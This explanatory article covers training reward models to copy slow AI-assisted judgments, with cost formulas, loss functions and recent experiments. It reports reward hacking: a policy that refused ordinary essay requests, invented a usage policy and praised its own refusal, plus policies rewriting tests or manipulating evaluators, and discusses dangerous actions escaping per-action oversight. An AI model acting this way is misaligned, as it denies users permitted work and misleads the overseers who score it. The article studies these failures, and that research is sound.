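# Distilling slow human-and-AI judgments into a reward model: how it works and how it fails

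## Why train on a copy of slow judgments instead of the judgments themselves?

Developers train AI systems partly by scoring their outputs. A person can judge some outputs at a glance, but a long contract, a research paper or a large code change may take hours, and help from another AI system, to score reliably. Training needs far more scores than people can produce at that pace. One solution is to collect a limited number of careful scores, train a fast model to predict them, and use that model to score the rest of the training run. This is a form of distillation, which in machine learning means training a fast model to reproduce the outputs of a slower process.

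### Policy, reward and reward model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries an output and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Researchers call the system being trained the policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the history of actions and observations to a distribution over the next action. For a chatbot, the history is the conversation and the action is the reply, so the policy is a rule, with some randomness, for choosing a reply based on the conversation.

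Tasks such as answering emails or running a business don't come with a reward the way a game comes with a score. Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed learning the reward from people instead. A user gives feedback on samples of behaviour, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict that feedback, and the policy trains against the predictions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a language model into an assistant, works this way. One advantage they list is that the user does not have to comment on everything the policy does. A policy could need weeks of real-time play to learn one Atari video game, and nobody can mark that much play frame by frame.

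In a slow judgment, or amplified judgment, a person deliberates at length with AI help and arrives at a slow score, which is a number or a preference. A reward model trained on slow scores predicts what the person would have concluded after deliberating, and the policy trains against that prediction.

A reward model's predictions can be wrong, and training tends to push the policy towards outputs where they are. Training maximises the predicted reward, called the proxy reward, rather than the quality people want. Experimenters therefore check the proxy against a more trusted measure, the gold score. Over-optimisation is training past the point where the gold score starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work on Atari games, in which the experimenters froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch.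 The agent's score according to the reward model climbed while its true game score plummeted.

Developers measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π for the trained policy, π₀ for the starting policy, x for an input and y for an output:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over outputs y drawn from π of log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

The KL divergence from the starting policy to the trained one is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. A policy that has not changed scores zero. A policy that now always gives an answer the starting policy gave once in a thousand tries scores ln 1000, or about 6.9. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to discourage the policy from moving far from where it started. The divergence doesn't measure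 whether a change is an improvement, so a policy that has improved a great deal may have the same value as one that has learned to exploit its reward model.

### The amplify-and-distil scheme

The idea of training on slow, AI-assisted judgments goes back to alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He proposed a scheme called ALBA in February 2016 and, in March 2017, restated the general strategy, which runs in a cycle.

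1. Designers start with a person, H, whose judgment they trust. They learn a reward function from H's judgments and train an agent, A, to maximise it. A is less capable than H but runs much faster.
2. H takes an hour over a question and may consult A thousands of times during that hour. The person and all those calls to A together make up a new judge, written Hᴬ.
3. Hᴬ defines a new reward, and the designers train a new agent, A⁺, on it. A⁺ runs as fast as A did and is more capable.
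4. H swaps the old assistant for A⁺, and the cycle starts again.

In the second step, amplification, a person (H) makes many calls to an assistant (A), and together they form a stronger but slower judge, Hᴬ. The training steps recover the lost speed. Christiano accepted that Hᴬ would cost thousands of times as much to run as A, because he required only that it eventually reach better decisions.

The case for the scheme is an argument by induction. If the judge is benign (roughly, it has no aims its designers would object to), good enough reward learning should yield a benign agent, and careful amplification of that agent should yield a benign judge for the next round. Christiano said in 2017 that neither claim had been formally stated yet, and that a small probability of error might grow from round to round. He thought there was perhaps as high as a 50% chance that the basic strategy could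 eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents.

Cost was a consideration in the design from the beginning. In slides for a talk, Christiano (2017) said the goal was to produce aligned versions of whatever AI systems turn out to work. If nobody can do that, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment. They would still have that incentive if a safe method made training a thousand times more expensive.

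### Three procedures under one name

Writers on this scheme have used "distillation" for three different procedures.

The simplest approach is imitation, in which the fast model learns to give the same answers as the slow process. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested this in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. An expert split each question into subquestions, copies of an agent answered them, and the expert combined the answers. The agent then learned to predict the combined answer by supervised learning. It learned almost as quickly as an agent that saw the correct answers from the start, and the expert had to supply only tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The expert was a hand-written program, so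 the experiment didn't test whether people can break up real problems in this way. Christiano and colleagues used no reward, which they treated as a simplification. They expected that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from the expert assisted by copies of the agent, then training the agent to maximise it.

In direct querying, the agent learns by reinforcement, and the slow judge scores a small share of its episodes (an episode is one complete attempt at a task). Those scores are slow judgments rather than a copy's predictions, but the algorithm must learn what it can from the many episodes without scores. Christiano calls this semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

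The remaining procedure trains a reward model on the slow scores and uses it to reward every episode, though nearly all of these rewards are guesses at the score the slow judge would have given. Unlike imitation, which copies the process that answers questions, this procedure copies the process that scores the answers.

In Christiano's early posts, distillation meant reinforcement learning with a judge who is consulted sparingly. In his 2017 account, the designers build a reward function from the overseer's judgments, and he counts how often training must consult the overseer. A learned reward model can therefore be one component of that process. Commenting on Vika's 2018 post *New safety research agenda*, which announced a paper by Leike and colleagues, he wrote that he usually considered semi-supervised reinforcement learning for the distillation step. He added that distillation should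 preserve alignment only if the expert is "smart enough" relative to the agent it trains. From here on, distillation means training a reward model on slow scores.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) argued that, with unlimited computation and perfect distillation, imitation and reinforcement learning both arrive at the answer the amplified judge rates highest. Two readers, Wei Dai and Rohin Shah, objected that the version of imitation it described already searched for the best-rated answer, which makes it a form of reinforcement learning. The objection looks right and weakens the claimed equivalence, but it doesn't undermine the practical comparison. Imitation can converge faster when good human demonstrations exist, and it is less likely to produce surprises. Reinforcement learning works better when the demonstrations are poor or hard to reproduce.

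The more basic reason is Leike and colleagues' assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, learning a reward for novels requires a slow process that can read a novel and say how good it is, while imitation requires one that can write a novel.

### What the judgments cost

Christiano broke the extra cost of his scheme into parts:

overhead = cost of reward learning + (share of episodes judged) × (relative cost of a judgment)

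The first term is the slowdown from learning a reward and making the agent robust, as a fraction of ordinary training cost. The share is the number of calls to the slow judge divided by the number of calls to the agent. The relative cost is how many times more one slow judgment costs than one run of the agent. He said he would be happy with values like these:

10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 10% + 10% = 20%

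The overhead depends mostly on the product of the share of episodes judged and the relative cost of a judgment. At a relative cost of 1000, judging one episode in a hundred instead of one in ten thousand raises the overhead to 10% + 1000%, so training costs about eleven times what it would with no overhead. Judging every episode makes it cost about a thousand times as much. As judgments become more careful and therefore more expensive, the share of episodes judged has to fall in proportion to keep training within budget.

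The formula also requires measuring computation and specialists' time in the same unit. Christiano was thinking mainly of computation, which an amplified judge uses heavily because it calls the agent so often. If including a specialist's time means that a judgment takes 5,000 times the resources of an output, his 20% becomes 60%. The method also requires training a sequence of agents, one per round. Christiano thought this manageable if the early agents need little training. For example, if each agent takes a fifth as long to train as the next, all the earlier ones together add only 25% to the training time of the last.

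Training on a copy can save many hours of human work. Suppose a policy produces a million outputs during training and a slow judgment takes one hour. Judging them all would take fifty people ten years, at 2,000 hours a year each. If those fifty people instead judge 10,000 outputs, they finish in five working weeks, and a reward model trained on those judgments can score the other 990,000. It can also score the next million with no more human work, provided it stays accurate on them.

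But 10,000 in a million is 1%, a hundred times the share in Christiano's example. His 0.01% would give the reward model only 100 slow scores to learn from. Whether the scheme is cheap to run depends on whether a good copy needs a hundred slow scores or ten thousand, and that number is an input to the formula.

Replacing people with an expensive AI judge lowers the price of each label, but the total cost still grows with the number of labels. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) makes this point about preference labels from GPT-4 and proposes having a model write small judging programs once, then running those programs to produce the labels. It reports using them to relabel 20,000 pairs of responses at about a fiftieth of the cost. Reward models trained on the new labels had in-domain accuracy competitive with that of models trained on the GPT-4 labels. This is encouraging for ordinary preference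 data, where a quick verdict is often good enough. It is weaker evidence about tasks where a sound verdict takes an hour, because a short program is least likely to capture the considerations that take that long to work out.

### Where slow scores come from

Several research programmes produce slow scores, and they differ mainly in what the AI assistant does during the judge's deliberation.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help the user evaluate an agent on a harder one. In their example, the harder task is writing a fantasy novel. Reading and assessing a whole novel for each reward would take a great deal of time, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The user draws on this help to give feedback, which trains the novelist's reward model. Each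 assistant has an easier task than the novelist and was itself trained with a reward model. In the discussion under Vika's post, Jan Leike described a simpler version in which one agent proposes a plan and another names the plan's largest weakness. The person decides whether it really is a weakness and how serious it is, then judges the plan accordingly.

Debate works in a similar way, but two copies of a model argue before a judge, each trying to expose flaws in the other's output. The judge's verdict is the slow score. Most experiments on debate have tested whether it helps the judge find the right answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats it explicitly as a way to label rewards. It tests whether a weaker judge assigns a better reward to a stronger model's answer after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser or seeing the answer alone.

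Google DeepMind calls this whole family of methods "amplified oversight". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets the target that feedback on an output should be as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect. The paper illustrates how this might work with a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that it does what the client wanted, but if a second AI system, trained to find flaws, points to a few suspect lines, a person can check those lines quickly.

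Shah and colleagues separate the problem of getting a good oversight signal from the problem of using it efficiently. The developer has a fixed supervision budget, made up of money for human raters and computing power for automated ones. Shah and colleagues expect amplified oversight of very powerful models to use too much of that budget to apply to every action in training, let alone in deployment. A reward model, in their account, is one of the simplest ways to approximate the signal with fewer resources. They also mention prompting a language model to do the judging, which uses even less of the budget because it needs no slow scores. But unless somebody collects slow scores to check the model's verdicts, nothing ties them to what a careful person would have concluded.

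It is still uncertain how much better the slow scores are than quick ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the results so far promising but mixed. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out errors, did better than individual human reviewers, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Debate has helped mainly when the debaters could see information that the judge could not. Shah and colleagues report that in one broad set of experiments without such a gap, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly. In another experiment, training models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points. If an hour of assisted deliberation produces hardly better judgments than a minute does, there is little reason to spend the hour or to train a model to copy the result.

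### Scarcity as the central difficulty

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 experiments, describes AI systems that take a great many actions. People would eventually understand any one action if they investigated it for long enough, but they don't have time to investigate them all. Oversight techniques then help by getting better judgments from each hour of human time. Shlegeris thinks this case is more central than the one people often use to describe scalable oversight, in which systems are smarter than their judges. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), for example, defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us on most skills relevant to the task.

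A commenter on the post gives the example of an AI system that adds a feature to a code base, tests it and submits the change for review. The reviewer must rate the change and decide whether it does active harm, such as adding a security hole. That requires understanding the relevant code, the tests and the purpose of the change, and may require reading through everything the system did to produce it. A competent engineer can do this once, but doing it for each of the thousands of attempts in a training run would be much harder.

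Shlegeris argues that a developer who must oversee many actions will spend far less on checking each one than on the whole project, and that the amount spent per action determines how subtle a bad action must be to go undetected. He thinks much of the risk comes from early transformative models that are not far beyond human ability. He finds it very plausible that a dangerous action by such a model would go undetected under an ordinary per-action budget, but implausible that it would if the developer spent the entire project budget checking it. He concedes that this distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, since no affordable effort would uncover them.

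If Shlegeris is right that good judgments exist but there are too few of them, a copy of slow judgments addresses the main problem. This argument assumes that more time brings the judge closer to the truth. Shah and colleagues give a reason to doubt that. People may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and extra time will not remove a bias that the judge shares with everyone else involved. In debate, a dishonest debater can also bury one false step among so many that neither side can locate it. Where such errors dominate, more labels and better copies will not remove them. Shlegeris's description seems to fit better for tasks like reviewing code, where extra hours do turn up extra faults.

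His argument also gives a reason to skip the copy. Reinforcement learning needs a million rewards because it is inefficient, and Shlegeris suggests that larger models may learn more from each label. The best strategy might then be to give a powerful model far fewer labels than developers use now, each much more expensive. If the number of labels fell far enough, slow judges could reward the policy directly. He asked for research on how the trade-off between the quality and quantity of labels changes with model size. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) studied this question for the task of drawing a capability out of a model at low cost, and found a range of conditions in which a mixture of cheap and expensive labels did substantially better than either kind alone. This result favours spending part of the budget on slow scores, but it does not show how few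 of them would be enough for reinforcement learning.

Even a developer with enough judges might want the copy for its speed. Shlegeris distinguishes throughput, the number of labels a fixed budget can buy, from latency, the time each label takes to arrive. Hiring more people raises throughput, but an hour-long judgment still takes an hour. Online training, in which the policy learns from feedback on its latest outputs, works worse when labels arrive late, because the policy has changed by then. A reward model scores outputs almost immediately, but Shah and colleagues note that it is less accurate than the expensive oversight it replaces and typically weaker than the AI system it judges.

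## How is a long judgment turned into a reward model, and what does the copy leave out?

Besides a score, a slow judgment usually produces notes, a list of objections, and reasons for accepting or dismissing each one. The grading trace is the written reasoning that leads to the score. Developers have to decide how much of this record to train the reward model on, and whether the finished model will write its own reasoning before scoring an output.

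### Training on the score alone

The simplest copy is a regression. The reward model reads an input x and an output y and produces a number r(x, y). Training pushes that number towards the slow score s by reducing the squared error:

loss = average of (r(x, y) − s)²

Developers usually take a language model and add a scalar head, a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. They can train the model to minimise the squared error between that number and the judge's score. If the judge gave an output 60, a prediction of 62 has a squared error of 4 and a prediction of 70 has a squared error of 100. Some developers instead use the Huber loss, which behaves like the squared error for small misses but grows only linearly for large ones, so a few erratic scores have less influence. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language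 Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of reward-model designs, give the cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model for assigning a low probability to the judge's verdict.

Regression trains the reward model on the judge's score but not on the reasons for it. Suppose a judge scores two answers about a peace treaty at 60 each. Answer A is lively but gives the wrong year, which the judge discovered only by looking it up. Answer B is accurate but dull. Both are 400 words long. A reward model could fit these scores with either of two rules. The fault rule starts at 90 and subtracts 30 for a factual error and 30 for dull writing. The length rule starts at 90 and subtracts 30 from any answer of more than 300 words.

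| Answer | Wrong year | Dull | Words | Fault rule | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (judged) | yes | no | 400 | 60 | 60 |
| B (judged) | no | yes | 400 | 60 | 60 |
| C (new) | no | no | 400 | 90 | 60 |
| D (new) | yes | yes | 200 | 30 | 90 |

Both rules fit the two slow scores perfectly, so squared error can't be used to choose between them, yet the rules rank the new answers in opposite orders. Under the length rule, a policy would get a higher reward for a short answer that is wrong and dull than for a longer one that is neither. The scores alone don't show whether to penalise the wrong year, the dull prose or something else that the two answers share. In a grading trace, the judge would have written that A gets the year wrong and that B is dull.

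More scores would help, because the length rule no longer fits once the judge has given 90 to some long answers and 30 to some short ones. A model that sees only scores can in principle infer the judge's reasons, but it needs many examples, and scores from slow judgments are scarce.

Some faults are also hard for the reward model to detect, however many scores it has. Suppose half of all lively answers give the wrong year, the judge gives those 60 and the others 90, and the reward model can't tell them apart. The prediction with the lowest squared error is 75 for all of them, so the policy gets the same reward whether or not it gets the year right.

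### Training on comparisons

Judges often compare two outputs instead of rating each one. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns a pair of rewards into a probability that the judge prefers the first output:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the judge's actual choice:

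loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

The loss is about 0.69 when both outputs get the same reward. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred output's reward is higher by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it is lower by 2. Adding 1,000 to both rewards doesn't change the loss, which depends only on the difference between them, so the reward model learns to rank the outputs but not to judge whether either is good.

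Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores often has little effect on training. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several outputs for the same input and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average, so the constant cancels out.

Losing the size of the difference matters more. A judge who would rate two outputs 90 and 60 produces the same label as one who would rate them 61 and 60. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert notes that some interfaces record the margin, such as the eight-point scale Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. But he says almost everyone reduces these judgments to a chosen and a rejected output before training. Comparisons also leave out the judge's reasons, just as ratings do. The two treaty answers are tied, so comparing them does not record either fault, and an interface that forces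 a choice would record a nearly random preference.

### Training on the reasoning

A copy can instead learn to produce the judge's reasoning. Here the reward model is a language model that reads an output, writes an assessment and ends with a score. Developers train it to predict the judge's grading trace one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the tokens of the trace, including the score at the end, and q is the probability the copy gives to each, then

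loss = −sum over t of log q(zₜ | x, y, z₁ … zₜ₋₁)

On the first treaty answer, the copy learns to write that the year is wrong before it gives the score of 60. This ties the penalty to the error, but the copy must write an assessment for every output it scores. It still loses anything the judge considered but didn't write down, including the work of AI assistants unless somebody logs it. The training loss counts every token equally, so a copy can achieve a low loss by matching the judge's usual phrasing and still miss the one sentence that identifies the error.

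Context distillation has the copy write the training text itself:

1. The copy reads an output together with the judge's feedback and writes its own assessment with that help.
2. Developers throw out any assessment that refers to the feedback.
3. They train the copy to write the remaining assessments from the output alone.

The training text is now in a style the copy already produces, and one slow judgment can yield several versions of that text. The copy loses the judge's wording and any point it missed in the first step. In both forms of trace training, a copy that has learned to write "the year is wrong" without looking anything up may start to report errors it has no way of detecting.

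The cheapest option doesn't change the model's weights. A person or a strong language model reads a few judgments and writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with instructions for weighing them. The rubric then goes into the prompt of an ordinary language model. It can include reasons that apply to many outputs, such as "check every date", but it leaves out reasons specific to one output and anything the writer failed to notice or put into words. Developers can also add complete graded examples to the prompt, but only a handful will fit.

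### Stories and research plans

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, compared most of these formats by training policies against them. They worked in two settings, with a strong Claude model standing in for the human expert in each:

- Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a critique of each story, deliberated about the score and then gave a mark out of 100.
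- Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a detailed report on each plan and then scored it.

The reward model started as a copy of the policy's own base model, so it was about as capable as the policy and much weaker than the judge. Ye and Benton measured success as the share of a performance gap recovered:

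gap recovered = (score after training on the copy − starting score) / (score after training on the judge itself − starting score)

The judge gave all of these scores. Training directly on its scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Recovery is measured as a percentage of those gains, so recovering 80% on stories means gaining about 31 points.

As the policy changes, its outputs drift away from those the reward model learned to score. Ye and Benton therefore refreshed the reward model at intervals:

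1. The judge assesses outputs from the starting policy, and the reward model trains on those judgments.
2. The policy trains against the reward model for a few hundred steps.
3. The judge assesses new outputs from the changed policy.
4. The reward model trains on the new judgments, and the policy resumes training from where it stopped.

When rubrics served as the reward model, the researchers changed them only if quality fell. The judge scored 100 outputs after every 50 training steps. The researchers checked this often because they had found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. If the judge's scores had dropped significantly, a strong model wrote new rubrics, each based on ten judged examples. For stories, the researchers produced 20 candidate rubrics, compared each one's scores with the judge's on 800 outputs, and averaged the scores from the best three. Most of the judgments were used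 to check the policy and choose between rubrics, and very few were used to write them.

| Reward model | Judgments used, stories | Gap recovered, stories | Judgments used, plans | Gap recovered, plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model with the judge's own prompt | for checks only | 8% | for checks only | 39% |
| Rubrics | about 3,000 | up to 35% | about 30 times fewer than direct training | about 35% |
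| Full-trace copy, smallest version | 3,000, then 1,500 a round | about 80% | 3,000, then 1,500 a round | 100% |
| Full-trace copy, largest version | 20,000, then 10,000 a round | 100% | 6,000, then 3,000 a round | 100% |

Rubrics helped a lot with stories, though almost all the improvement came from the first rewrite. They did not help with research plans, where the weak model, Haiku 4.5, did slightly better with the judge's original prompt. Haiku 4.5 was already a much better grader than Qwen3-8B, the weak model used for stories, so it may have needed less guidance. Adding complete graded examples to the prompt mostly failed too, except that giving each story topic its own examples recovered about 35% of the gap with some 5,000 judgments. That method did not help with research plans.

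Training on traces worked much better once there were enough of them. With too few, the story grader agreed with the judge less than it had before training, so Ye and Benton recommend a large first batch. The refreshes also mattered. When Ye and Benton trained new policies from scratch against the finished story graders, the graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had seen only the starting policy's stories, did not. All the graders agreed with the judge about equally well near the start of training, and the difference appeared only after several hundred steps.

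Score-only training failed quickly. Ye and Benton gave Qwen3-8B a scalar head and trained it with the Huber loss on as many judgments as the largest full-trace copy used. In every round, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps. Each refresh restored the grader's agreement with the judge on the policy's current stories, but the agreement soon collapsed again. The trace copies went 500 to 800 steps between refreshes.

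In context distillation, the numerical score was unnecessary. Ye and Benton compared a copy given the judge's full trace with one given only the critique. With the same amount of data, both recovered about 80% of the gap on stories. This could make human feedback easier to collect, because experts could write comments without having to score each output consistently.

Ye and Benton also tried to get more from each judgment by choosing which outputs to include in the prompts. They compared random selection with picking the outputs on which the weak grader's repeated scores varied most, and with picking those on which it disagreed most with the judge. Neither alternative improved the grader's agreement with the judge. Two prompts based on the same examples differed more than the selection methods did. The test drew five to ten examples per prompt from a pool of about 100 outputs, so careful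 selection might still help when a reward model trains on thousands.

One attempt to predict whether a reward model would hold up compared its scores with the judge's. For each input, it measured how far each output scored above or below the others under the judge and under the reward model, then correlated the two sets of differences. Among similar rubrics, a higher correlation usually meant better results. But the correlation did not reliably predict how a whole run would go, because the judge's scores sometimes fell while it was still positive, and estimates based on it were too optimistic. Measuring it with little noise also took around a thousand judgments, which is a lot of time when each one is slow.

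These label counts help estimate how many slow scores a good copy needs. The rubric run used 3,000 judgments, about a fiftieth of what direct training used on stories, so direct training used roughly 150,000. The smallest full-trace copy used up to 20 times fewer than direct training, or about 7,500. That is 5%, five hundred times the share in Christiano's example. At his relative cost of 1,000, the overhead would be 10% + 5,000%.

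The experiment is a small-scale substitute for human oversight. A language model played the expert, and its scores for the same story typically varied by only four or five points out of 100. Ye and Benton studied two tasks and two pairs of models, with one or two runs per method, and saw significant variation between runs that differed only in random seed. The judge also wrote only a critique of a 1,000-word text, which a small model could imitate in a single response. An hour of human deliberation with thousands of calls to an assistant would leave a far longer record, or a summary that omits most of what happened.

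### Missing reasons and missing thinking time

Unlike the trace copies, Ye and Benton's score-only grader never saw the judge's reasons and wrote nothing before giving its score. Either difference could explain why it failed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) help separate the two explanations in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored outputs from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to copy it on about 164,000 judged outputs, trained policies against the copies for up to 1,200 steps, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

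Copies that learned only from scores and answered immediately led to severe over-optimisation at every size tested, from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, although it set in later with larger copies.

Liu, Yu and colleagues then gave a 14-billion-parameter copy some of the judge's reasons, in the form of a rubric that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each instruction. The copy read the rubric and gave a score without thinking first. This raised its agreement with the judge from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect, but policies trained against it still over-optimised.

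They also tried thinking time without the reasons. These copies wrote reasoning of their own before scoring, and reinforcement learning rewarded them only for the accuracy of the final number:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − judge's score)² / 81

A score three points out earns 0.89, however good or bad the reasoning behind it. Policies trained against these copies over-optimised as well.

The copies that held up first learned to reproduce the judge's reasoning and then went through the same reinforcement learning. Policies trained against 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter copies of this kind earned rising scores from gpt-oss-120b throughout training. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained copies on reasoning traces averaging about 43, 200 and 980 tokens, and the shortest traces led to the worst over-optimisation. A 1.7-billion-parameter copy trained on full reasoning eventually failed, though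 less severely than its score-only counterpart, which suggests that a copy also needs enough capacity to use what it learns.

The size of the advantage would have been hard to guess from ordinary accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter copy that wrote reasoning scored 85.9 on agreement with the judge, slightly below the 14-billion-parameter copy that saw only scores. The advantage became clear only when policies trained against the two copies.

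The rising scores don't show that the outputs improved. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from one successful policy and found the same trick in all of them. The policy refused an ordinary request, such as writing an essay about good habits, made up the text of a usage policy that prohibited it, and added a note praising its own refusal. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave these outputs high scores. The best copies were close enough to the judge for the policy to find one of the judge's weaknesses, so the experiment is still good evidence about how to copy a judge.

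Writing out reasoning also loses some of the speed that distillation was meant to provide. Liu, Yu and colleagues used as many machines to run the reasoning copies as to train the policy. Comparing outputs was slower still, because comparing every pair among eight outputs takes 28 judgments instead of eight scores, and training took about six times as long. As with scores, a copy that reasoned held up under gpt-oss-120b's evaluation, through similar tricks, and one that answered immediately did not.

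### The compute-gap argument

The architecture of language models gives a more general reason to expect immediate scores to fall short. The models are usually transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers, so a copy with a scalar head has a limited number of consecutive steps in which to reach its score. A slow judge can take as many steps as the task needs. To check a payment clause in a contract, a lawyer might look up a defined term, follow it to a schedule, find an exception there and recalculate the amount owed, with each step depending on the one before. If a check needs more dependent steps than the copy can perform, the copy won't learn to carry it out by training on more slow scores. It can only learn signs that usually accompany a sound contract. Writing a trace eases the limit because each new token can build on the earlier ones.

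*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument for the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The test is to replace that reasoning with text that a shallow procedure could produce and measure how much accuracy the model loses. On tasks the paper calls maximally serial, in which the steps can't run in parallel, the model's accuracy depends entirely on what the chain contains. No training method can produce a transformer that keeps this accuracy without the chain, because the limit is on what the model can compute when it answers.

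A written trace can also be too short. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and limited how much it could write before answering. When the task was to decide whether a route exists between two points in a network, limits of 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the accuracy the model gained from writing freely. A limit of 200 words was enough for near-perfect accuracy at one problem size, but with any fixed limit, accuracy fell as the problems grew. A reward model with a fixed budget for its traces could likewise become less accurate as contracts get longer. Having enough space to write doesn't ensure a correct answer. On a counting task, GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped straight to a wrong total.

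Earlier attempts to compress reasoning had mixed results. In 2024, researchers trained Llama-2-70B-chat, now an old model, to immediately give the answers it had reached by slower methods. One of those methods judged pairs of chatbot replies by listing criteria, assessing the replies on each and combining the results. This took five to six times as much computation as an ordinary verdict. After training, the model needed only four tokens per verdict and agreed with human judges more often than the slow method did. The same approach worked poorly on school mathematics problems, where each step relies on the last.

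That older experiment also seems to contradict Ye and Benton. In seven of eight subject areas, graders trained on the verdict alone agreed with people more often than graders trained to write out the assessment. But the experiment measured agreement on a fixed set of replies and never trained a policy against the graders. Liu, Yu and colleagues' results show that such agreement can be a poor predictor of what happens when a policy is trained against a grader.

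A recent result suggests that much written reasoning is longer than it needs to be. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adjusted a model's internal state once, just before it began to answer. Across 25 tasks, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's direct answers from 46% to 85%. Full chains of thought reached 69% and used about ten times as many tokens. Results on Qwen 2.5 7B were similar.

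Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate adjustment for each question, using internal states from the model's own reasoning on that question, sorted by whether they led to the correct answer. This isn't a ready-made fast judge, because a reward model must score new outputs for which nobody has yet done the slow reasoning or established the right score. The model also still wrote a short answer, so the result doesn't conflict with a theorem about tasks that need many consecutive steps. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that future work could train models to find these states without help. If that succeeded, the gap between quick and slow scoring would shrink for many ordinary tasks.

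How much the compute gap matters therefore depends on what the judge is checking. A single pass is probably enough to notice dull prose, but it may not be enough to find a flaw in a proof, a large code change or a chain of contract clauses. Catching the wrong year in the treaty answer takes one fact, and a copy that never learned that fact won't recover it by writing for longer, so it needs a way to look the year up. Developers could reserve long traces for the outputs that need them, which is the idea behind reward models that combine quick and slow scoring.

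### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

A reward model that lacks the judge's reasons or thinking time can't distinguish between outputs that a careful judge would tell apart. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) place such failures in a general framework they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. They define reward hacking as a policy earning a high reward while failing at, or damaging, what its developers wanted.

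In their notation, the true value of an output depends on a rich set of features z, such as truthfulness, tone and safety:

r*(x, y) = f(z; x, y)

Nobody can measure all of z, so developers build an evaluator that compresses it:

e(x, y) = C(z; x, y)

The compression operator, C, gives many different outputs the same score. Wang and colleagues call each group of outputs that share a score an equivalence class. In their example, a valid proof and a completely fabricated argument could fall into the same class.

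They attribute reward hacking to three forces. Compression creates blind spots, where true value can drop while the reward stays high. Optimisation pushes the policy into these blind spots, because earning reward there is often easier than doing the task well. The evaluator and the policy then adapt to each other during training, which can make the blind spots permanent.

Wang and colleagues use the framework to sort reward hacking by what the policy exploits. The policy can exploit surface features such as length or politeness. If the evaluator checks only the final answer, a lucky guess with made-up reasoning can pass for a real solution. The policy can also manipulate the evaluator, like the policies that invented rules to justify their refusals. In the most serious cases, it interferes with the surrounding system, for example by rewriting the tests that check its code.

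The hypothesis describes the score-only copies well, but "compression" covers two different losses. The first is the reason for a score, which the model needs in order to score other answers correctly. The judge gave both treaty answers 60 because they seemed equally good, so a reward model that also gives them 60 has made no mistake, but the score leaves out that reason. The second loss is the difference between answers. The model that gave 75 to every lively answer, right or wrong, merged answers that the judge would have scored 30 points apart. Only this second loss gives the policy something to exploit directly. The problem can't be that a reward is a single number, since the true value r* in Wang and colleagues' formula is a single number too.

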